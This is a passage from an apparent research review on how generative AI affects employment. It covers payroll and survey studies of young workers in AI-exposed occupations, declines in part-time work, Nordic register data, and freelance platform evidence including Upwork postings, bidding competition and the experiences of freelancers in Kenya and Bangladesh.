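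A rough calculation suggests that AI accounted for a small share of the inflow into gig work, at least until the spring of 2026. The same article cites a Goldman estimate that AI displaces about 16,000 American jobs a month, or 192,000 a year. If one in five of those workers turned to gig work, AI would add about 38,000 gig workers a year. The number of platform workers in tax records grew by about 300,000 in 2023, so AI's contribution would be roughly an eighth of a normal year's growth. The share could be higher if people who lose their jobs are more likely to turn to gigs than people whose hours fall. The calculation also leaves out young people firms never hired, and AI has become more capable since.

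If layoffs rose sharply, the apps might not absorb many more people. According to Goldman's analysis, demand for rides and deliveries tends to fall in downturns, so there would be less work just as more people needed it. Additional drivers would also leave fewer trips for each. Snow reports that in China the number of ride-hailing drivers tripled between 2020 and 2024 while rides grew by only 60 percent. That cut the average driver's trips almost by half, even before robotaxis take a significant share.

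## Employment and payroll records since ChatGPT

Since ChatGPT came out, American employers have hired fewer young people into the occupations most exposed to AI. Older workers in those occupations have mostly kept their jobs, and part-time work in them has become less common. These findings come from payroll records, government registers and the monthly household survey, and mainly describe people who currently work in exposed occupations. Researchers know much less about people who left those occupations and have hardly studied whether AI leads to second jobs or self-employment.

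### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records from ADP, whose clients employ more than 26 million Americans. It follows a fixed set of firms, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, from January 2021 to June 2026, and sorts occupations into five groups using Eloundou and colleagues' AI exposure scores.

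They found no widespread job losses. Employment at these firms grew by about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, exposed occupations shrank while the others grew. This table sets employment in November 2022 at 100:

| Workers aged 22 to 25 | November 2022 | June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
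| Two most exposed fifths of occupations | 100 | 89 |
| Other three fifths | 100 | 110 |

If employment of young workers in the exposed occupations had grown as fast as in the less exposed ones, its index would have reached 110. It reached 89, which is 19 percent lower. In July 2025 the gap was 15 percent. About half of the 19 percent gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so it is not the share of young workers who lost a job.

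Since 2022, the rate at which young workers leave their jobs has fallen at least as much in the occupations most exposed to AI as in the least exposed, while hiring has fallen behind in the most exposed. Nearly everyone who was 22 to 25 in November 2022 had turned 26 by June 2026, so employment figures for that age group at the two dates mostly compare different groups of early-career workers.

Suppose a woman who would have been hired as a customer service agent in 2022 applies for similar jobs in 2026, gets no offers and starts delivering groceries. She was not laid off, so she would not appear in studies of gig work after a layoff, such as the Uber study in the previous section. She also probably can't claim unemployment benefits, which usually depend on past work.

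Pay has changed less than hiring. Base salaries followed similar paths in occupations more and less exposed to AI. But base pay leaves out overtime, bonuses, commissions and tips, which tend to vary more than salaries. If a call-centre agent who works 40 hours a week at $20 an hour loses five hours of weekly overtime at $30, her weekly pay falls from $950 to $800, or 16 percent, but the ADP pay figures don't change.

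The effect on young workers also seems to depend on how people use AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data on conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI from those where they mostly work with it. For young workers, employment fell in the first group and held steady or grew in the second.

The 19 percent gap may be too large for the country as a whole. ADP's clients are bigger than the average American firm, and few in the sample have under ten employees. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their results with the Census Bureau's American Community Survey for 2022 to 2024. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind that in the least exposed fifth by 13 percentage points in the ADP data but only 2 points in the survey, too small a gap to distinguish from zero. The two sources agreed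 closely in professional, information and financial services (23 and 21 points). Some of the young people whom ADP's clients didn't hire may have found work at smaller firms.

The employment gap for young workers shrinks by about half when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for the share of graduates in each occupation, and they do not claim that AI caused it. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of their latest update, they report that estimates allowing for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to technical choices.

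Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, looked for the same pattern in the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which the Census Bureau builds largely from employers' unemployment insurance reports. In the 21 states they could compare over a long period, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by about 13 percent in the most exposed industries between the year before ChatGPT and the end of 2025, while it rose by about 9 percent in other industries. They also found a relative decline in the CPS, but that decline almost disappeared when they gave every combination of occupation, state and month equal weight.

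The Quarterly Workforce Indicators also count jobs that start and end within the same quarter, which makes them one of the few sources on very short jobs. Each of these jobs adds one hire and one departure, so it raises both counts without changing net employment. These jobs affected the counts more during and after the 2001 and 2008 recessions than they have recently. Meng and Chen caution that they can't tell from their data whether young people's jobs have become shorter. They also cite French research on permanent contracts, which found that employers hired fewer young people into exposed jobs and ended fewer of their contracts.

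### A national survey with newer exposure scores

The CPS covers the self-employed, whom payroll data from ADP's clients leave out, as well as part-time workers and the staff of small firms. In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026) matched CPS data to new exposure scores that change as AI improves. The scores cover four stages: machine learning before ChatGPT, chatbots, reasoning models and AI agents.

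Three language models rated about 99,000 small pieces of work at each stage. They estimated how much of the time AI could save, how much of the work it could complete without a person, and how much of it people would still do better. The score is the average of these ratings, with the last one reversed:

exposure = (time saved + work AI completes alone + (100 − work people do better)) ÷ 3

Suppose AI agents could save a claims clerk 80 percent of the time spent on letters and complete 60 percent of the letters alone, and people would do better than the agents on 20 percent. The task's score would be the average of 80, 60 and 80 (the percentage of letters on which people would not do better), or about 73. The average score across all occupations rose from 12 at the first stage to 45 at the fourth.

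Dominski and colleagues then compared the first half of 2023 with the first half of 2026. They tested whether, among occupations with a similar mix of workers, those whose scores had risen more also saw larger changes in employment, unemployment and hours. They report results for a 12-point difference in how much the score rose (one standard deviation), which is roughly the gap between the average office support occupation and the average computer occupation.

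| Group | Number of workers | Unemployment rate | Share working part-time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All workers | −1.9% | +0.16 points | −0.74 points* |
| Under 30 | −7.9%* | −0.04 points | +0.13 points |
| 30 to 49 | +0.7% | +0.31 points* | −1.05 points* |
| 50 to 64 | −0.8% | +0.21 points | −0.80 points |
| No bachelor's degree | −5.2%* | −0.01 points | −0.22 points |
| Bachelor's degree or more | +2.9% | +0.55 points* | −1.09 points* |

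The estimated decline for workers under 30 is 3 to 5 percent in comparisons that end in 2025 and about 8 percent in those that end in 2026. Dominski and colleagues found no such decline in the years before ChatGPT, but like the ADP researchers, they do not claim to have isolated the effect of AI.

The CPS assigns unemployed people to the occupation of their last job. Unemployment among young people who had last worked as customer service agents did not rise, as it would have if employers had laid off many of them. This suggests that fewer young people were getting these jobs. Applicants who had never worked in customer service would not appear in this figure.

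Unemployment among graduates rose by about half a percentage point. The number of graduates aged 30 to 49 working full-time in exposed occupations also rose, so Dominski and colleagues think there was more movement in both directions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research on California unemployment claims that found signs of more layoffs among exposed graduates. These findings better fit the idea that workers lose jobs to AI and need another income, but neither shows what kind of work these graduates found next.

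The fall in young workers was concentrated among those without a degree. Office support occupations accounted for 42 percent of it, and customer service representatives alone for about a quarter. Computer occupations accounted for only 2 percent.

Someone who would have worked in a call centre is less likely than a lawyer or programmer to have savings, and so has less time to wait for a secure job. Fewer call-centre jobs would therefore fit poorly with Beraja and Zorzi's expectation that language-based AI would mostly affect people who can borrow while they look for work.

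### Less part-time work

The fall in part-time work is the most relevant result for insecure work. The share of people working part-time fell by 0.74 percentage points for each 12 points of extra exposure to AI, while across all occupations it rose by 0.67 points over the same period. If employers were responding to AI by cutting clerks' hours, part-time work should have become more common in exposed occupations.

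The part-time share fell mainly among people aged 30 and over. Among workers under 30, the number in exposed occupations fell but the part-time share hardly changed. Average weekly hours in the main job rose by about 12 minutes, mostly because there were fewer part-time workers.

A smaller share of part-time workers could mean that jobs have improved or that some people have lost theirs. The number of part-time workers fell by about 7 percent, and the number of full-time workers did not clearly change. In an office with 90 full-time and 10 part-time staff, a 7 percent fall in part-time staff would be 0.7 people. The number of full-time staff would rise by 0.8 percent if the employer made their jobs full-time, and would stay the same if they left and nobody replaced them. The margin of error for full-time employment is nearly 3 percent in either direction, so the estimate is too imprecise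 to distinguish between these two cases.

The study also combines people who want part-time hours with people who want full-time work and can't get it. A larger fall in voluntary part-time work could therefore have hidden a rise in involuntary part-time work.

The fall in the part-time share is also less certain than the drop in young workers. The share fell in every version of the analysis, but the fall was not statistically significant when Dominski and colleagues compared occupations only within the same broad group, such as office support, or weighted all occupations equally. The result is still evidence against a widespread move from full-time to part-time hours among people who remain in exposed occupations.

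### Records from the Nordic countries

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including office clerks, journalists and software developers, to find out who used it. They received about 25,000 complete responses in late 2024, linked them to monthly records of earnings and hours through December 2024, and compared chatbot users with non-users before and after ChatGPT's release.

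Chatbot users earned more than similar non-users, by about 9 percent where their employer encouraged use, but the whole gap existed before ChatGPT. After its release, the difference in earnings or hours between the two groups did not change by more than 2 percent, even for people who used chatbots every day or said they saved over an hour a day. Most users reported spending the time they saved on other tasks at work.

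The survey covered only people working in one of the 11 exposed occupations in June 2024, so it excluded, for example, a clerk who had left in 2023 to deliver parcels. Earnings of chatbot users who changed occupation grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish workers, but these were mainly people who had moved into one of the 11 occupations. The survey can't show whether people who moved out of them were worse off.

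Humlum and Vestergaard partly addressed this problem with a second comparison. They used the register to identify everyone who had worked at the surveyed workplaces before chatbots arrived, and followed them even if they later left. Hours changed by about the same amount for people from workplaces that encouraged chatbot use as for people from other workplaces. This is the closest any of these studies comes to following workers out of exposed jobs.

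The earnings and hours data cover only employees, so a clerk who left to work entirely for herself would appear to have no hours. If many more clerks had done this at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, average hours there should have fallen. They didn't, so it seems unlikely that large numbers of Danish office workers became freelancers because their employers adopted chatbots, at least before the end of 2024. The result doesn't rule out second jobs, and it predates the spread of reasoning models and AI agents.

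Hernæs and Kostøl (2026), in *Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?*, tracked private-sector employment in Norway to February 2026. Since October 2022, it had grown by 0.1 percent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.3 percent in the least exposed fifth. They found some decline among young workers in a few occupations, such as software development, but no clear decline across the most exposed occupations as a whole.

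Low AI use does not explain this, since 35 percent of Norwegian workers used generative AI at work in 2025, the highest share in Europe, according to Norwegian SciTech News' *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (2026). Facius and Iacono, in *Labor Market Consequences of Generative AI*, also found no robust evidence in Norwegian registers up to March 2025 that AI had displaced young workers or any other age group.

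The Norwegian register is hard to use for studying insecure work because it counts each combination of a person and an employer as a job and excludes self-employment. If a bookkeeper loses a full-time job and takes two part-time jobs at different firms, the number of jobs rises by one, although the new jobs may be less secure than the old one. If she becomes a freelance bookkeeper instead, she no longer appears in the register.

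The other Nordic results are mixed. Kauhanen and Rouvinen's *Artificial Intelligence Has Not Impacted Youth Labor Market Outcomes in Finland* found no evidence that AI had displaced young workers or slowed their wage growth. Hernæs and Kostøl cite Swedish research that found employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed quarter of occupations had fallen by 5.5 percent by the first half of 2025, after allowing for changes at each firm. AlphaGalileo's news release about the Swedish research, *Generative AI is making it harder for young people*, attributes the fall in job adverts mainly to a weak economy. But Magnus Lodefalk, one of the researchers, says AI seems to have caused part of the fall in young people's employment.

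### Almost no research on second jobs or self-employment

Almost nobody seems to have studied whether workers with high AI exposure are more likely to take a second job, become self-employed or work part-time involuntarily. None of the studies above reports separate results for any of these outcomes. Dominski and colleagues describe the evidence on AI and part-time work as "limited and mixed", and their own analysis doesn't examine why people work part-time.

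The ADP study mentions multiple jobs only when they are full-time. In a given month, fewer than 0.1 percent of workers in the sample have full-time jobs at more than one of the firms. This reveals very little about second jobs in general, because most are part-time and many would be with firms outside the sample.

Researchers could study second jobs, self-employment and involuntary part-time work with the CPS, but its sample is small. Each month it includes, on average, fewer than ten multiple jobholders in each of roughly 450 occupations. Researchers would have to combine several months or group occupations, and could probably detect only large effects.

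The national totals for second jobs and self-employment suggest that any overall effect has been small so far, but totals can hide changes in smaller groups. Multiple jobholding rose among people aged 20 to 24 in the same years that firms hired fewer of them into jobs exposed to AI. Nobody has yet shown whether the people with second jobs are the ones who would otherwise have been hired into the exposed jobs.

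### When workers leave an exposed occupation

Most of these studies compare occupations, so a worker who changes occupation can move from the exposed group to the comparison group. If a claims clerk becomes a courier, the CPS records her as a courier with a low exposure score, and her lower income counts towards the average for couriers rather than clerks. This can make clerks look better off.

In this invented example, a region has 1,000 claims clerks, 900 working full-time for $4,000 a month and 100 working part-time for $1,800. Insurers use AI to cut 40 full-time and 40 part-time jobs. All 80 people start delivering for an app, where the former full-time clerks make $2,600 a month after costs and the former part-time clerks make $1,300.

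| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People working as clerks | 1,000 | 920 |
| Share of clerks working part-time | 10% | 6.5% |
| Average monthly pay of people working as clerks | $3,780 | $3,857 |
| Average monthly income of the original 1,000 clerks | $3,780 | $3,704 |

The remaining clerks are more likely to work full-time, and their average pay is 2 percent higher, although nobody got a raise. The 80 who left lost about a third of their income, and the average income of the original 1,000 people fell by 2 percent. A study that looked only at the occupation would find fewer clerks, with better jobs on average, but would miss the move into gig work.

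Dominski and colleagues found that part-time work fell and that average hourly earnings in exposed occupations rose by about 2 percent. When they accounted for workers' characteristics, pay for a given type of worker had not changed, so the average rose because different people were doing the jobs. The fall in part-time work could have the same cause.

Some bad outcomes are visible in at least some sources. The table shows how four changes in a clerk's working life would appear in the main data used here.

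| What happens to the clerk | ADP main sample | CPS | Norwegian register | Danish register, following the person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| She leaves and delivers for an app full-time | She disappears | Self-employed courier | She disappears | Her recorded hours fall to zero |
| She keeps her job and delivers in the evenings | No change | Clerk with a second job | No change | No change |
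| Her employer cuts her to 22 hours | She disappears | Part-time clerk | No change | Her recorded hours fall |
| She loses her job and takes two 20-hour jobs | She disappears | Full-time worker with two jobs | One job becomes two | Her total hours may not change |

The ADP sample includes only full-time employees, so a move to part-time hours looks the same as a lost job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis with part-time and temporary workers included, and the results were similar. This suggests that the gap among young workers isn't mainly due to firms moving them to shorter hours. Researchers can't detect evening gig work in the ADP data, because a clerk who does gig driving after work has the same payroll record as one who goes home.

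The available evidence doesn't suggest that people have left exposed occupations in large numbers. In the ADP data, young workers' rate of leaving has fallen. Dominski and colleagues tracked the same CPS respondents from month to month and found that, in more exposed occupations, the number of workers under 30 who left each month fell by about 0.2 per 100. But the margin of error is about plus or minus 1 per 100, so the data are also consistent with a rise of 0.8 per 100 a month, or almost 10 per 100 a year.

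The larger gap in the data is probably people who never got into an exposed occupation. Dominski and colleagues estimate that the number of young people entering these occupations from unemployment or from outside the labour force fell by 0.5 per 100 workers a month, though this was only marginally significant. The result was clearer among those without a degree, for whom the fall was about 1 per 100. A young man who would have become an office clerk but now delivers food has never had an exposed job, so his record contains no occupation that would let researchers connect him to AI.

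To measure how many people like him or the claims clerk now do insecure work, researchers would have to follow individuals over time, include the self-employed, and know which occupation people had left or trained for. The tax records that Garin and colleagues used show both wages and platform earnings for the same people, but the published counts end in 2023, and Dominski and colleagues found the largest declines in young workers in 2026.

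## Freelance platforms since ChatGPT

Within months of ChatGPT's release, clients on freelance websites were posting fewer jobs of the kind it could do, such as writing and translation. Conditions for freelancers in those fields were still worsening in early 2026. This is the clearest evidence so far that AI has taken paid work from people, but those people were already freelancers, with short contracts and few benefits. Platform records are of little use for judging whether AI pushes employees into freelancing. They are more useful for judging whether an office worker who loses her job could make a living selling the same skills online.

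### Why freelance sites make a good test

A company that needs less copywriting may take years to employ fewer copywriters. It might wait for one to resign, or keep her because she also answers press enquiries. By contrast, a client on Upwork can stop posting jobs. Most contracts there cover one short, well-defined piece of work, with no notice period or severance pay, and the site records each one.

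Freelance platforms also supply a comparison group. ChatGPT came out suddenly, and at first it could proofread text but not edit video. Proofreaders and video editors used the same platforms and faced broadly the same economy, so if proofreaders' contracts fell relative to video editors' just after the release, ChatGPT is the most likely reason.

Freelance sites are a small and unusual part of the labour market, though. Upwork, one of the largest, handled $914 million of work in the third quarter of 2026 (Upwork, 2026). Most of Upwork's freelancers win contracts only occasionally. Siddiq and Zhang found that even those who had won at least one contract in 2022 won none in 52 percent of the quarters between 2021 and early 2026.

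AI can also take over a short remote job more easily than an employee's whole role, so a 20 percent fall in proofreading jobs on Upwork wouldn't necessarily lead publishers to dismiss 20 percent of their proofreaders. As with payroll files, researchers lose track of anyone who leaves the platform, whether they have found a permanent job, started billing clients directly, or given up.

### The first studies

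Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou published one of the first studies in 2024 and summarised it in Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*. They compared Upwork freelancers who offered copy-editing, proofreading and other text work with freelancers in fields that early AI tools hardly affected, such as data entry and video editing. After ChatGPT came out, the text freelancers' monthly contracts fell by about 2 percent and their earnings by about 5 percent, so the typical contract was probably smaller or worse paid.

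Freelancers who sold images suffered losses of the same size after the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney came out earlier in 2022. The same effect in a different group at a different time makes coincidence a less likely explanation. The data covered only six to eight months after each release, and the losses were still growing when the data ended.

Hui, Reshef and Zhou also found that freelancers with the best records lost more than others in the same occupation. But in payroll data, experienced workers have mostly kept their jobs. One possible reason is that a client on Upwork decides for each job whether a top-rated writer is worth the extra money, while an employer also values what a long-serving employee knows about the firm.

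Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu counted job postings instead of contracts. Postings for writing and coding work that AI could automate fell by 21 percent relative to more manual work, and postings for image creation fell by 17 percent, as summarized in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025).

A 21 percent fall in postings is compatible with a 2 percent fall in contracts because the two studies measured different things. A proofreader who loses a fifth of her usual jobs but picks up some data entry will report only slightly fewer contracts. Some freelancers also leave, which reduces competition for the remaining jobs. Postings are the better measure of what clients want, while contracts and earnings better reflect how freelancers fare.

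Ole Teutloff and colleagues found that demand for skills AI could replace, such as writing and translation, fell by 20 to 50 percent, according to a summary by Stevens (2026) in *Payrolls to Prompts*. The review in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* adds that short jobs declined most. In work that complements AI, such as programming machine-learning systems, experienced freelancers found more work and beginners found less. The losses among top freelancers and among beginners therefore seem to come from different kinds of work. Clients have less reason to pay for the best person when AI can do most of the job, but they want someone with experience when the job is to build something with AI.

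### Crowding into programming

Freelancers could respond to these changes by leaving, competing harder for the remaining jobs, or changing what they sell. In *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) used data on 1.6 million jobs and the bids for them from a large freelance site between September 2021 and August 2023. They grouped jobs that needed similar skills into 1,082 small markets and compared the markets whose skills most closely matched ChatGPT's abilities with the rest.

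| Change in exposed markets relative to others | Estimate in the paper | Converted to a percentage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Job postings | −22.1% | −20% |
| Bids | −16.8% | −15% |
| Value of completed contracts | −31.5% | −27% |
| Average bids per job | +13.8% | +15% |

The last column is needed because Liu and colleagues read their logarithmic results directly as percentages, which slightly exaggerates the falls. The comparison group is also small, since 917 of the markets counted as exposed. But the drop in postings is close to the one Demirci, Hannane and Zhu found.

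The number of bids fell by less than the number of jobs, so competition increased. It increased most in programming, where bids per job rose by roughly 22 percent, compared with 9 percent in other exposed markets. Programming jobs had declined about as much as the others, but freelancers already on the site were moving into programming, which paid more ($345 per job on average, against $239) and which ChatGPT had made easier to do without much training.

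More bids per job mean more unpaid work for freelancers. If bids on a typical programming job rise from 20 to 24, for example, a freelancer with average chances has to write 24 proposals, on average, for each contract she wins. At 15 minutes each, that takes six unpaid hours instead of five.

Freelancers who had earned money before ChatGPT and kept relying on work exposed to AI earned about a fifth less. Those who moved towards programming had no clear loss, and their earnings per bid rose by almost 12 percent. But they were mainly freelancers with top ratings or good earnings, who might have done better anyway. A beginner who made the same move could end up competing with better-known freelancers for a shrinking number of jobs.

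Shun Yiu, Robert Seamans and Manav Raj also found that freelancers in exposed fields moved into other kinds of work and bid on higher-value contracts, but their results for skilled freelancers differed from those of Liu and colleagues. In the published version, *Worker Repositioning and Technological Change*, highly skilled freelancers were less likely than others to make either change. Liu and colleagues measured skill by client ratings and earnings per bid, whereas an earlier version of the other study used the level of skill that a freelancer's past jobs had required. Someone with perfect ratings for simple transcription would count as highly skilled by the first measure but not the second.

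Knowledge at Wharton describes that earlier version, which covered 312,143 freelancers. Those active before ChatGPT submitted 51 to 62 percent fewer bids after its release. Some of that drop may be ordinary turnover, since any fixed group of freelancers will tend to bid less over time as some leave. Total contracts and earnings on the site held steady. In the earlier version, skilled freelancers were also turning to cheaper jobs, so it remains unclear whether freelancers have generally moved to higher-priced or lower-priced work.

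The earlier version also found many more people bidding on software and data work, especially from abroad. This is the closest evidence in the platform studies of an inflow of new freelancers, but the researchers did not know whether the newcomers had lost a job. Freelance copywriting online is probably a poor fallback for a copywriter whose employer replaces her with AI, since clients there can use the same AI. Driving and delivery apps, where sign-ups rose in 2025 and 2026, don't have that problem yet.

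### Do skills count for less?

Siddiq and Zhang tested for commoditization, in which buyers care less about a worker's skills and more about price. They used records of 49,610 Upwork freelancers and the 2.26 million contracts those freelancers won between January 2021 and March 2026.

Siddiq and Zhang divided each freelancer's profile into four parts: self-description, credentials (education, past jobs and portfolio), reputation on the site, and hourly rate. For every quarter, they used a statistical model to predict from these parts how many contracts each freelancer would win. They then used Shapley values to calculate how much each part contributed to the prediction. This method adds the parts to the model in every possible order and averages the difference each one makes.

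Here is an invented example with only two parts.

| What the model knows | Predicted contracts in a quarter |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing about this freelancer | 2.0 |
| Her reputation | 3.0 |
| Her hourly rate | 2.4 |
| Both | 3.6 |

Reputation adds 1.0 contracts if it enters the model before the hourly rate and 1.2 if it enters after, so its contribution is the average, 1.1. The hourly rate adds 0.4 or 0.6, depending on the order, for an average of 0.5. The two contributions add up to the difference of 1.6 between the first row and the last.

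Siddiq and Zhang used difference-in-differences to compare how these contributions changed in the job categories most exposed to AI, such as translation, and in unexposed ones. They also compared freelancers whose profiles were strong before ChatGPT with those whose profiles were weak, and freelancers who charged high rates with those who charged low rates.

| Change in the most exposed categories relative to unexposed ones | Since ChatGPT | April 2025 to March 2026 |
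| --- | --- | --- |
| Contracts per freelancer | −7.0% | −9.6% |
| Contribution of skills and reputation | −7.8% | −10.1% |
| Contribution of price | +1.1% | +1.8% |
| Contracts of strong-profile freelancers relative to weak-profile ones | −6.2% | −10.3% |
| Contracts of expensive freelancers relative to cheap ones | −3.2% (not significant) | −7.9% |

The 7.8 percent fall is weaker evidence than it looks, because it could result from clients ordering fewer translations, even if they still hired the best-qualified person each time. The contributions have to add up to the predicted number of contracts, so when translators won fewer contracts, at least one contribution had to fall. Profiles show who is a translator, so the model could attribute the drop in contracts to translators' profiles.

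The last two rows of the table are more convincing. Strong profiles lost more of their advantage in the exposed categories, and by the final year work had also shifted towards cheaper freelancers. If clients had started to treat a high rate as a sign of quality, work would have shifted towards more expensive ones. The result for strong profiles also agrees with what Hui, Reshef and Zhou found for top-rated freelancers.

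Siddiq and Zhang copied the profiles only once, in March 2026. If a translator rewrote her profile in 2025 to advertise editing of AI drafts, their model used that text to explain her contracts in 2021. They rebuilt each freelancer's reputation quarter by quarter, but had only one hourly rate for each person. Their results therefore show that contracts moved to freelancers with lower rates, but not whether individual freelancers cut their rates. The importance of price had also begun to shift slightly before ChatGPT.

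The sample leaves out people who had closed their accounts by March 2026. Those who did worst were probably the most likely to leave, so the true losses may be larger. The sample also excludes anyone who won a first contract after 2022, including employees who turned to Upwork after losing a job to AI.

### What clients do instead

Stevens, who works at Ramp, a company that handles card payments and invoices for businesses, used its records to study the clients. The study covers firms that paid for work on sites such as Upwork and Fiverr in each of the first two quarters of 2022. These sites' share of the firms' spending fell from 0.66 percent at the end of 2021 to 0.14 percent in the third quarter of 2025, while the share that went to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85 percent. More than half of the firms that used freelance sites in the second quarter of 2022 spent nothing on them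 three years later.

Some of that fall would have happened without AI. A firm that hired a freelancer in early 2022 to build its website may have had no need for one in 2025. Stevens included only firms that were using the sites in early 2022, so the total fell as such projects ended, with no firms that started hiring freelancers later to offset the decline. The same problem affects the comparison between firms, because those that had relied most on freelancers had the most room to cut back. Stevens acknowledges that these firms' spending on freelancers was also unusually high in late 2021.

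The firms that had relied most on freelancers also increased their AI spending most, by 0.8 percentage points more than the firms that had relied least on them. Finished projects don't explain this increase, which makes it more likely that AI replaced some of the freelance work. However, firms that hire online may be quicker to adopt new technology in general.

Stevens estimates that the firms that had relied most on freelancers spent 3 cents more on AI for each dollar they cut from freelance sites. For the next group, the figure was 30 cents. These estimates leave out the cost of the firm's own staff. Suppose a shop paid a freelancer $1,000 for product descriptions and now spends $30 on AI. If a marketing assistant who earns $30 an hour takes five hours to write the prompts and check the results, the shop saves $820, not $970. In this example, some of the work has moved from a freelancer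 to an employee, whereas people usually worry about work moving from employees to freelancers.

Replacing freelancers accounts for only a small part of these firms' spending on AI. The share of the firms' budgets going to AI companies rose by more than five times as much as the share going to freelancers fell.

Comparing what people ask ChatGPT with what they hire freelancers for gives a similar picture of which work is moving. Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026), in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, found that content writing made up 14.5 percent of a sample of ChatGPT conversations but only 1.3 percent of Upwork job posts in the first half of 2026, down from about 1.8 percent a year earlier. Video and animation, which people rarely use ChatGPT for, grew from 8.6 to 10 percent of posts.

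Chin and colleagues compared ChatGPT use with changes in Upwork jobs across 63 categories of work. In 43 of them, either people used ChatGPT heavily and the category's share of Upwork jobs fell, or they used it little and the share rose. Another 14 categories lost share even though few people used ChatGPT for them, so AI was not the only influence. ChatGPT use and Upwork jobs are both measured as shares of their totals, so a category's share of jobs can rise while its number of jobs falls. The researchers work for OpenAI and Upwork, and they present the results as a description, not as proof that ChatGPT use caused the changes.

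They also found that projects involving AI had fixed budgets about 52 percent higher than other projects in the same category and month. These are the budgets clients posted, not what freelancers received. The AI projects also range from building a chatbot to cleaning up its output, which may pay very differently.

*From Producing to Validating* (Rajpal, 2026) argues that clients increasingly write the first draft with AI and then pay a freelancer less to correct it than they once paid for an original. Translators faced this earlier, when agencies began paying them a reduced rate to correct machine translations. Correcting a fluent but wrong text can take as much care as writing a new one. Rajpal's evidence from freelancers is thin, because the interviews were still under way when the paper appeared. However, Chin and colleagues cite earlier Upwork research that found small jobs done with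 AI were becoming more common and less well paid, while demand grew for complex work, including supervising AI.

Freelance postings for writing and coding fell by about a fifth in 2023, although AI could not complete most freelance projects on its own. Even in October 2025, *Remote Labor Index* (2025) reported that AI agents could automate fewer than 3 percent of 240 freelance projects from 23 fields, and the models available in 2023 were much weaker. A client who can produce a decent draft with a chatbot may no longer need the writer, even if no AI agent could have done the whole job. Agents have become much more capable since that test, so the 3 percent figure is now useful only as a baseline.

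Upwork's accounts now also show a decline. Upwork (2025) reported record revenue of $201.7 million and 794,000 active clients for the third quarter of 2025. By the second quarter of 2026, the number of active clients had fallen to 763,000, and the value of work on the site was 3.6 percent lower than a year before. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $186 million, 8 percent lower than a year before.

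According to PYMNTS's *Upwork Navigates Cross-Currents as AI Reshapes Freelance Demand*, Upwork considered about 10 percent of its volume especially exposed to AI, and this work was disappearing faster than the company had expected. If all other work had stayed level, the exposed tenth would have had to shrink by more than a third in a year to produce the overall decline in volume. At the same time, the average client was spending 5 percent more. Upwork is concentrating on larger clients and more complex projects, which leaves less work for freelancers who are just starting out. Its main competitor, Fiverr (2025), similarly told investors in November 2025 that it was investing in AI and more expensive services to get its marketplace growing faster again.

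### Freelancers in Kenya and Bangladesh

Most people who sell their work on freelance platforms live outside rich countries. On the site that Liu and colleagues studied, 92 percent came from developing economies. Freelancers there with regular earnings made about $493 a month. Those who kept relying on work exposed to ChatGPT lost an average of about $1,230 a year, equal to 18 percent of average output per person in those economies.

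Two studies from November 2026 questioned freelancers directly. Both samples are too small to represent a whole country, and both researchers recruited partly through referrals. For *AI-Driven Transformation of Platform Work*, Latif (2026) surveyed 52 online freelancers in Nairobi in 2024 and interviewed 20 of them. They rated their worry about losing work to AI from 0 (not at all concerned) to 4 (extremely concerned). On average, writers rated it 2.4, web and software developers 2.0, virtual assistants 1.8 and transcribers 1.3.

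These answers do not match Latif's predictions. Latif had scored the tasks in each occupation for how easily AI could take them over, and writers came out as the least vulnerable group and developers as the most. Writers scored low partly because 35 percent of their work is unpaid, such as searching for clients and updating a profile, and AI can speed that up. Writers may have worried more because, in 2024, clients were already using AI for writing.

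Worry about AI did not clearly affect how confident the Kenyan freelancers were of finding enough work in the next six months. Those who had more control over their workload and were more satisfied with their finances were more confident. Freelance income already varied a great deal before AI, and many were used to uncertainty. Theo, a software developer, told Latif that you may have a lot of work today and then "in the next three months there are no jobs coming your way".

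Interviews in Bangladesh a year later contain more about falling prices. Hasan (2026), in *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, interviewed 30 online freelancers between May and August 2025. Twenty-one used generative AI in their work, 16 said it was replacing freelance work, and 13 were in both groups. Most of those 16 thought it would replace the work of others, such as beginners, people who did not update their skills, or people in another line of business.

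Sajjad Hossain, a freelancer, told Hasan that his community had an unwritten rule against designing a logo for less than five dollars, but that designers now charged one to three dollars. He blamed first the newcomers who undercut everyone else, then design templates and AI. "The easier the work became, the more the pricing came down," he said. He had switched from design to academic writing.

The option of using AI can also lower freelancers' prices, even when nobody uses it. Israt Jahan, who does marketing work, said that when she asks clients why they are offering less, they answer, "I can do this with AI, too." Even if the client couldn't do the job with AI, she may accept the lower price because she believes him or needs the money. A freelancer with savings or other clients can refuse the lower price, but 18 of the 30 people Hasan interviewed were supporting their families at least in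 part.

Only three of the 30 freelancers described pressure on prices directly, and Hasan knew what clients said only from the freelancers. Hasan suggests checking the pattern with platform data by tracking what clients offer for the same task over time and measuring the share of jobs that go to new accounts. The second measure would also show whether people who lose other work can still start freelancing.

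## AI training work, driverless taxis and the switch from staff to contractors

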